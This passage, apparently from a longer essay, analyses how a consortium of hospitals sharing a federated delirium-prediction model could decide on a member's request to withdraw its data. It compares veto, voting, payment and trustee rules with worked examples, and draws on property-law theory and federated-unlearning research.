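Suppose the delirium consortium gives its model to four other hospitals. Each adapts it to its own patients and passes the result to three clinics. There are now 16 derived models, and the consortium knows of four of them. A then leaves, and the consortium sends out a deletion notice. If each recipient has an 80 per cent chance of acting on the notice and passing it on, about three of the four hospitals and eight of the twelve clinics will comply, leaving about five models unchanged.

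To act on the notice, a hospital that adapted the old version has to start again from the new one and repeat its own training, and its clinics then have to do the same. If the hospital kept A's contribution as a separate module, it could delete that module instead, unless it has trained all the modules together or used the old model's answers to train a smaller model.

A public release makes the chain impossible to follow. People have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times. A promise attached to a release can also get lost. As one participant in the forum discussion of *Apertus* points out, someone who accepts the use policy can pass the unmodified model on under its open-source licence, and the next user need only comply with the licence. That user may therefore never see the policy that mentions the deletion filter.

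Grasshoff and colleagues suggest that published models could include an update mechanism like the one for ordinary software, but they note that models are large and that nobody could force users to install the updates. Sending new versions everywhere would also give more people two versions to compare, which is a privacy risk. These problems are smallest where only one organisation holds the model, as NHS England does with Foresight, because replacing one file changes the model for everyone. The five hospitals could get close to this by running the delirium model on one shared server that none of them can copy from, although a hospital that left would lose access to the model the same day.

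## Which decision rule fits: individual right, veto, vote, payment or trustee?

If the hospitals built the delirium model from separate modules, hospital A can take its module out without making the others do any work. If they used federated averaging, A's departure costs the others computing and perhaps accuracy, so their agreement has to settle whose wishes prevail. It can do this in five basic ways:

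- Individual right: any party can force the removal of its own data.
- Veto: removal needs everyone's agreement.
- Vote: a majority decides, with one vote each or with votes weighted by records.
- Payment: a party can have its data removed at a set price, or the others can keep the data in at a set price.
- Trustee: an independent person or panel decides.

Suppose hospital A wants its data removed, which would cost each of the other four hospitals 15 in computing, staff time and lost accuracy. All amounts are in thousands of euros. The removal makes the five hospitals 20 worse off in total if leaving is worth 40 to A, and 20 better off if it is worth 80. The table assumes that everyone knows these figures, follows its own interest and makes no side deals.

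| Rule | Leaving is worth 40 to A | Leaving is worth 80 to A | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual right | A leaves, a net loss of 20 | A leaves, a net gain of 20 | The other four lose 60 |
| Veto | A stays | A stays, and the group forgoes 20 | A gives up what leaving was worth |
| Majority vote | A stays, outvoted four to one | A stays, and the group forgoes 20 | A gives up what leaving was worth |
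| Payment of 60 by A | A stays | A leaves and is 20 better off | A pays each of the others 15 |
| Panel that weighs the totals | A stays | A leaves | A in the first case, the other four in the second unless the panel orders compensation |

With an individual right, A doesn't have to justify its decision, and organisations will probably join more readily if they know they can get out. But A has no reason to consider the 60 that the other four lose. When leaving is worth 40 to A, the others could pay it 50 to stay, which costs them 12.50 each instead of the 15 each would lose if A left. Each would prefer the others to pay, though, and if one refuses, the remaining three have to pay 16.67 each. That is more than they would lose by letting A go, so the deal fails unless A lowers its price. Such payments also encourage hospitals that never meant to leave to threaten to do so.

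A veto protects hospitals that have built their work around the model, since none of them suffers a loss it hasn't accepted. If leaving is worth 80 to A, it could pay the other four hospitals 18 each for their agreement and still gain 8. But all four know that A needs every signature. If each demands 21, the total is 84 and A stays, although all five could have gained from a deal.

Voting gives every hospital a say and prevents any one of them from holding out, but it counts hospitals, or records, regardless of how much each has at stake. If the whole loss of 60 fell on E, then B, C and D would have no reason to object, and A could win four to one even when leaving was worth only 40. DESCA's template prevents this by giving a severely affected party a veto, but that lets a single hospital hold out again. Side deals make voting worse. If the loss is split evenly, A needs two more votes and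 could buy them for 15 each or less, because a hospital that refuses may lose 15 and get nothing. If A pays 15 each, it gains 10, the two hospitals it pays break even, and the other two lose 15 each. Weighting votes by records helps A further, because it has 40 per cent of the records and needs only C's 15 per cent for a majority.

Charging A for leaving makes it weigh the others' loss against its own reasons, which it can keep private. Alternatively, A could have the right to leave, and the other four could keep its data by paying A what leaving is worth to it. If leaving is worth 40 to A, they pay 10 each and A stays, but if it is worth 80, they let A go. The data leave in the same cases under both versions, but A is much better off when the others have to pay. Both versions work badly for a party with strong reasons and little money. Hospital E might care more about leaving than A does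 and still be unable to pay 60.

The best argument for a trustee is that it can consider things that have no price and people who have no say in the decision, such as the patients who depend on the model. But a trustee gets its information from parties that gain by exaggerating, and it doesn't suffer from its own mistakes.

### Rights that can be blocked, bought or not sold at all

Lawyers have argued about this choice for half a century in the terms of *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972). The paper separates the question of who holds an entitlement, such as the right to make noise or the right to silence, from the question of how the law protects it. Under a property rule, nobody can take the entitlement unless the holder agrees to a price. Under a liability rule, somebody can take or destroy it by paying an amount set by an outside body. An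 inalienable entitlement can't be sold, even if the holder is willing.

The individual right and the veto are both property rules, but they differ in who holds the entitlement. An exit fee set by an outsider is a liability rule. Votes and panels are ways to make the collective decisions that Calabresi and Melamed's scheme requires.

"Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability" illustrates the choice between requiring owners' consent and having a public body set the price with a tract of land called Guidacres, which has 1,000 owners. A neighbouring town of 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each, or $10 million, to turn it into a park. The owners value their plots at $8,000 each, or $8 million in all. Everyone could gain from the sale, but owners who guess that the town would pay more may hold out for a share of the extra $2 million. Some citizens may claim that they don't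 want a park, hoping that others will pay for it. If a public body sets both the compensation and a tax to fund it, the park goes ahead.

This solution can underpay owners. One owner, Taney, says his plot is worth $12,000 to him, although his neighbours sold identical plots for $10,000. He may be bluffing or he may love the place. The public body can't tell which, so it pays the "objective" value and risks taking his land for less than he would have accepted. Hospital A's reasons for leaving could be just as hard to verify, because an auditor can estimate what A's records are worth but not how much A regrets sharing them.

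Five hospitals can negotiate much more easily than 1,000 owners, which favours letting them bargain. Bargaining among 10,000 patients would be unworkable. *Optional Law in Property* reports that many writers think some kinds of liability rule do better than bargaining even when negotiation is easy, while property scholars reply that these writers' examples aren't really about property.

### When too many can say no

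Vetoes can also waste a resource that everybody values. In 1998 the legal scholar Michael Heller called this the tragedy of the anticommons, the reverse of the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a resource by overusing it. Buchanan and Yoon, in *Symmetric Tragedies*, trace the problem to "multiple rights to exclude". Heller's best-known example was Moscow after communism, where shops stood empty while traders sold from kiosks. So many people held rights over a shop that nobody could easily get all the permissions needed to open it.

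Sawers (2010), in *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia*, attributes the kiosks instead to scarce credit, which favoured businesses that needed less capital, and to taxes, corruption and organised crime, which discouraged traders from growing. This weakens the Moscow example, but the hold-out argument doesn't depend on it.

In a consortium, the effect of a veto depends on what it blocks. If any hospital can block a removal, A may be stuck in a model it wants to leave. If the agreement retires the model whenever a member leaves, every member can block its use, which is closer to Heller's empty shops. Suppose each member has a 90 per cent chance of staying satisfied for a year, independently of the others. The model then has a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of surviving the year with five hospitals, and about a 0.1 per cent chance with 64 parties.

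### When only A knows what leaving is worth

In practice the others won't know whether leaving is worth 40 or 80 to A. Suppose they consider any value from 0 to 100 equally likely, and the loss to the four is still 60. Ideally, A would leave only when leaving is worth more than 60. That happens in 40 per cent of cases, and the average gain in those cases is 20, so no rule can achieve an average gain of more than 8 per request.

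Under a veto, each of the four names a price for its agreement. If three ask for 23, A can pay the fourth at most 100 − 69 = 31, and the fourth loses money below 15. The fourth's best price is halfway between, also 23. The four prices add up to 92, so A almost never leaves. A single negotiator acting for all four would ask for 80, halfway between 60 and 100. Separate bargaining is worse for A and earns the four less on average, 2.56 instead of 4.

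| Rule | A leaves if leaving is worth | Average result for all five |
|---|---|---|
| Individual right, no deals | Any amount | −10 |
| Individual right, and the four jointly offer A 30 to stay | More than 30 | +3.5 |
| Veto, no deals | It never leaves | 0 |
| Veto, four separate prices of 23 | More than 92 | +2.9 |
| Veto, one joint price of 80 | More than 80 | +6 |
| Fixed exit fee of 60 | More than 60 | +8 |
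| Fixed exit fee of 30 or 90 | More than 30 or 90 | +3.5 |

A joint offer of 30 serves the four best, since a higher offer would persuade A more often but cost more each time. The exact numbers depend on the assumed range, but the fee does well for a more general reason, which is that A compares it with its own reasons and nobody else has to discover them. Small mistakes in setting the fee also do little harm, since a fee of 50 or 70 still achieves 7.5 of the possible 8.

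Someone has to estimate the others' loss, and the four will exaggerate it if they receive the money. An invoice for computing is easy to check, but a claim about lost accuracy on one ward is harder to check. A panel also has to find out A's reasons. If it believed whatever A said, A would always claim 100. If it learned nothing, it would refuse every request, since the average value of 50 is below 60. It can do better when there is evidence of A's reasons, such as a breach of the agreement or complaints from patients.

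### When one departure draws others after it

These calculations treat A's departure as a single event. Ding, Wei and Berry (2023), in *Strategic Data Revocation in Federated Unlearning*, model a group of users who decide at the same time how much of their data to leave in a finished model. Each user's payoff has three parts:

1. The benefit from the model, ln(D + ε), where D is all the data that remain. The logarithm means that extra data help less and less. The number ε is large for users who could do well without the model.
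2. A privacy cost, which rises with the amount and the unusualness of the data that the user leaves in.
3. A retraining cost, which rises with the user's own remaining data and with how much the others have withdrawn, counting unusual data more heavily.

In one example of this formula, five identical users each have one unit of data, and ε is 10. A user who stays has a privacy cost of 0.05, plus a retraining cost of 0.05 for each user who leaves.

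- If the other four stay, staying gives ln(15) − 0.05 = 2.66 and leaving gives ln(14) = 2.64. The fifth user stays.
- If the other four leave, staying gives ln(11) − 0.05 − 0.20 = 2.15 and leaving gives ln(10) = 2.30. The fifth user leaves too.

Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change their mind. Yet every user is worse off when all leave, with 2.30 instead of 2.66. Ding and colleagues prove that the two outcomes can coexist, and say this happens when users' data differ greatly, retraining is expensive, datasets are small and privacy worries are weak. The first three conditions could easily hold in a hospital consortium.

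A simulation with ten users made one user's data 50 times as unusual. That user, who had withdrawn nothing before, then withdrew part of its data, and two others went from partial to full withdrawal. When retraining costs the users nothing, the pattern reverses. People withdraw more if others stay, since they still get a good model from other people's data. So a consortium that charged the leaver for retraining would remove the cost that drives the chain of departures in this model.

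Letting users withdraw only part of their data can also reduce the amount that remains. Some users who would have withdrawn everything now leave some in, but others who would have withdrawn nothing now take some out, so the total can rise or fall.

Ding and colleagues assume that users ignore their own effect on the amount of retraining. This is reasonable for a phone keyboard with a billion users. For five hospitals, the assumption matters only if one withdraws part of its records. They tested their model on simulated groups of two and ten users with invented preferences, so nobody knows how often real parties would behave this way.

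### Paying people to stay

In Ding, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivized Federated Learning and Unlearning*, a server tries to keep its most useful contributors:

1. The server offers contracts, each with an amount of data and a reward.
2. Users choose a contract and train the model together.
3. Users now learn how unusual their data are, and so how much privacy they have risked. Each decides whether to withdraw, and anyone who leaves returns the whole reward.
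4. The server pays some of the leavers to stay, and those who remain carry out the unlearning.

The server favours users who contribute most to the model's accuracy, with some allowance for what they cost to keep. By the fourth step it has each user's costs, so it offers just enough to make staying as good as leaving. A hospital that is the only source of data on a rare condition would have more bargaining power than other users, because it could refuse the first offer and wait for a better one.

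Withdrawal decisions can again settle into more than one stable pattern. The researchers' algorithm starts with everyone staying and lets people leave until no one else wants to, which finds the stable pattern with the fewest departures. A consortium that starts from mutual distrust could end up in a worse one.

In simulations, the scheme cut the server's costs by up to 53.91 per cent compared with setting joining rewards without considering later departures. It saved at most 11.59 per cent compared with never paying anyone to stay, which is the better measure of what retention payments are worth. The savings came at the users' expense. The basic simulation used 5,000 users with made-up costs and no real data.

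### Charging for withdrawal

*Upcycling Noise for Federated Unlearning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which the leaver and the server do the unlearning and the remaining parties do nothing. It is for federations that already add random noise to the model for privacy. The leaver trains its own copy of the model backwards, to make it worse on the leaver's data, and the server adds more noise if necessary.

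The leaver chooses ε, which here measures how much the result may still differ from a retrained model, so a smaller ε means stricter forgetting. The server charges a penalty of p / (ε² + 1). With p at 10, the leaver pays 1 for an ε of 3, 5 for an ε of 1, and 8 for an ε of 0.5. The server sets p first, knowing how the leaver will respond, and Chen and colleagues derive formulas for each side's best choice.

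In tests on four datasets with ten simulated parties, the unlearning method took about 5 or 6 seconds, while retraining took between 129 and 1,864. Its accuracy was between 1.6 and 8.1 percentage points lower than retraining's. The default ε of 5 is a very loose guarantee of forgetting, because it allows an outcome to be almost 150 times as likely under one procedure as under the other. The penalty was tested only in simulations with invented parameters.

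The penalty also goes to the server, although the other parties lose accuracy too. If the delirium consortium copied this scheme, A would pay the operator, while B, C, D and E would each lose 15 and have no say. Charging more for more thorough deletion may be sensible between companies, but it would be indefensible when a patient has a legal right to deletion.

### Buying data back at a rising price

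A buyer that doesn't know how much people value their privacy can raise its offer until enough of them accept. *The Price of Ignorance* (Han, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a mobile network that has trained a language model on its customers' data. Every customer can have their data deleted. The network offers a price for each unit of data a customer leaves in, and raises it step by step until it has kept as much as it wants or buying more isn't worth the price.

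Customers value each further deletion a little less than the one before. In the researchers' default setting, a customer with 6,000 units and a middling concern for privacy sells nothing at a price of 0.002, about 1,000 units at 0.003, and about 3,000 in total at 0.005. These answers give the network the information it needs without customers having to explain their reasons.

Han and colleagues compared the rising price with personalised prices set by an imaginary server that knows everybody's preferences. They added up the gains of the network and its customers over 5,000 simulated runs, with ten customers in each. The total was about 1,977 with the rising price and 1,968 with personalised prices. In theory personalised prices can't do worse, so the small difference is presumably simulation error. In a simpler version of the model, the total was about 1,988 with the rising price, 1,520 with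 an earlier single-price scheme and 1,329 when everyone deleted everything.

The result changes when customers offer more data than the network wants. The network has to choose whose data to buy without knowing who minds least, and the rising price achieved only 61 per cent of what personalised prices did. Han and colleagues expect excess supply to be rare, but it could easily happen in a consortium where most patients don't object.

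The researchers assume that customers respond to each price without trying to outguess the network, that their concern for privacy doesn't change, and that everybody knows how much accuracy each deletion costs. They also discuss free-riding, in which a customer deletes their own data and still benefits from a model that others keep accurate. Free-riding had little effect in the simulations, which involved no real customers, because the researchers had made most simulated customers care much more about privacy than accuracy.

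### Which claims can go to a vote or carry a price

These models don't address whether people should be able to sell their right to leave. European law largely rules this out for a patient's right to erasure, since patients can't waive the right or lose it through a vote by other patients. At most, a company could pay a patient not to request erasure for now. It couldn't buy lasting access, because the patient could change their mind later.

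Calabresi and Melamed give several reasons why a society might forbid a sale, and some of them fit health data. The sale may hurt third parties in ways nobody can measure, as when a woman's genetic data reveal something about her brother. People may also want protection from their own temporary weakness, since a patient who needs money this month could sell a right that matters for decades.

They also warn that such bans often make some people richer and others poorer, whatever the stated reason. When the law forbids sellers to exclude liability for faulty products, injured buyers gain, while everybody else pays a slightly higher price. Similarly, if every patient can always withdraw, the cost of retraining falls partly on those who never do. That seems fair in return for the protection, and scheduled retraining keeps the cost low. A panel may still have to judge whether a legal exception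 applies to a request, but the patient can challenge its decision before a data protection authority or a court.

Community claims are harder because they involve many people, and the law often gives those people no joint right. A vote among the hospitals would be the worst rule for them. If 400 of the consortium's 10,000 records come from one Indigenous community, that community would have 4 per cent of a vote weighted by records, and no vote if only hospitals could take part. Payment is little better, since no outsider can put a price on the harm done by a study that contradicts a people's account of their origins. The hospitals could instead treat the community as a party with an individual right to leave, and let its own institutions decide when to use it. Members who disagree would then need some protection within the community, where a vote may be appropriate. If removal is no longer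 possible because copies of the model have spread too widely, the community can still ask for seats on a panel that controls further access, as the Lacks family did, although it should ask for more than a minority.

The positions are reversed in a safety dispute, such as when the other hospitals suspect that someone has falsified D's labels and D wants its data to stay. Requiring D's agreement would protect the culprit. If any hospital could remove another's data, it could present a quarrel as a safety concern, and a majority could do the same to an unpopular member. Payment from D would not make dangerous predictions acceptable, because the harm falls on patients. Safety disputes are the strongest case for an expert panel, because evidence can settle whether the labels are wrong, and D can respond to that evidence.

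A panel takes time, so any hospital should be able to have the suspect version suspended while the panel investigates. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the data are poisoned, in which case leaving the model in use during the two-week investigation would do harm worth 200. Suspending it would do harm worth 30. The expected harm of leaving it in use is 40, so suspension is worth it even though four in five such alarms are false. To discourage careless alarms, the hospital that raised one could pay part of the cost if the panel finds it had no reasonable grounds. D should pay for retraining if it falsified the labels or ignored obvious errors. If an outsider attacked D despite reasonable precautions, sharing the cost would give every hospital a reason to report problems early.

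Payment fits purely commercial claims best. If a drug company wants to leave a federation because it has found a better partner, its reasons and the others' losses are both mostly financial. The companies can agree on a formula before training starts, when none of them knows whether it will be the one to leave. The formula could charge the actual cost of retraining plus a fixed amount for lost accuracy, and waive the retraining cost if the leaver waits until the model is next trained from scratch. An outside accountant can check the bill. The leaver doesn't have to buy consent from each of the other companies, and its competitors don't learn why it is going.

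Hospital A's new board falls between these cases. It objects to the old terms although no patient has complained, so its claim is much like a company's, and a fee for the retraining would be reasonable. But if 40 of A's 4,000 patients have withdrawn their consent, the hospitals have to deal with those requests anyway, and A should owe nothing for them. A could therefore avoid the fee by encouraging all its patients to withdraw, which would turn the board's decision into thousands of free individual requests. The consortium can't forbid patients to act on such advice, and it would struggle to prove that A's letter did more than tell them their rights. The cheapest protection is to set a fee low enough that A would rather pay it than write to 4,000 people.
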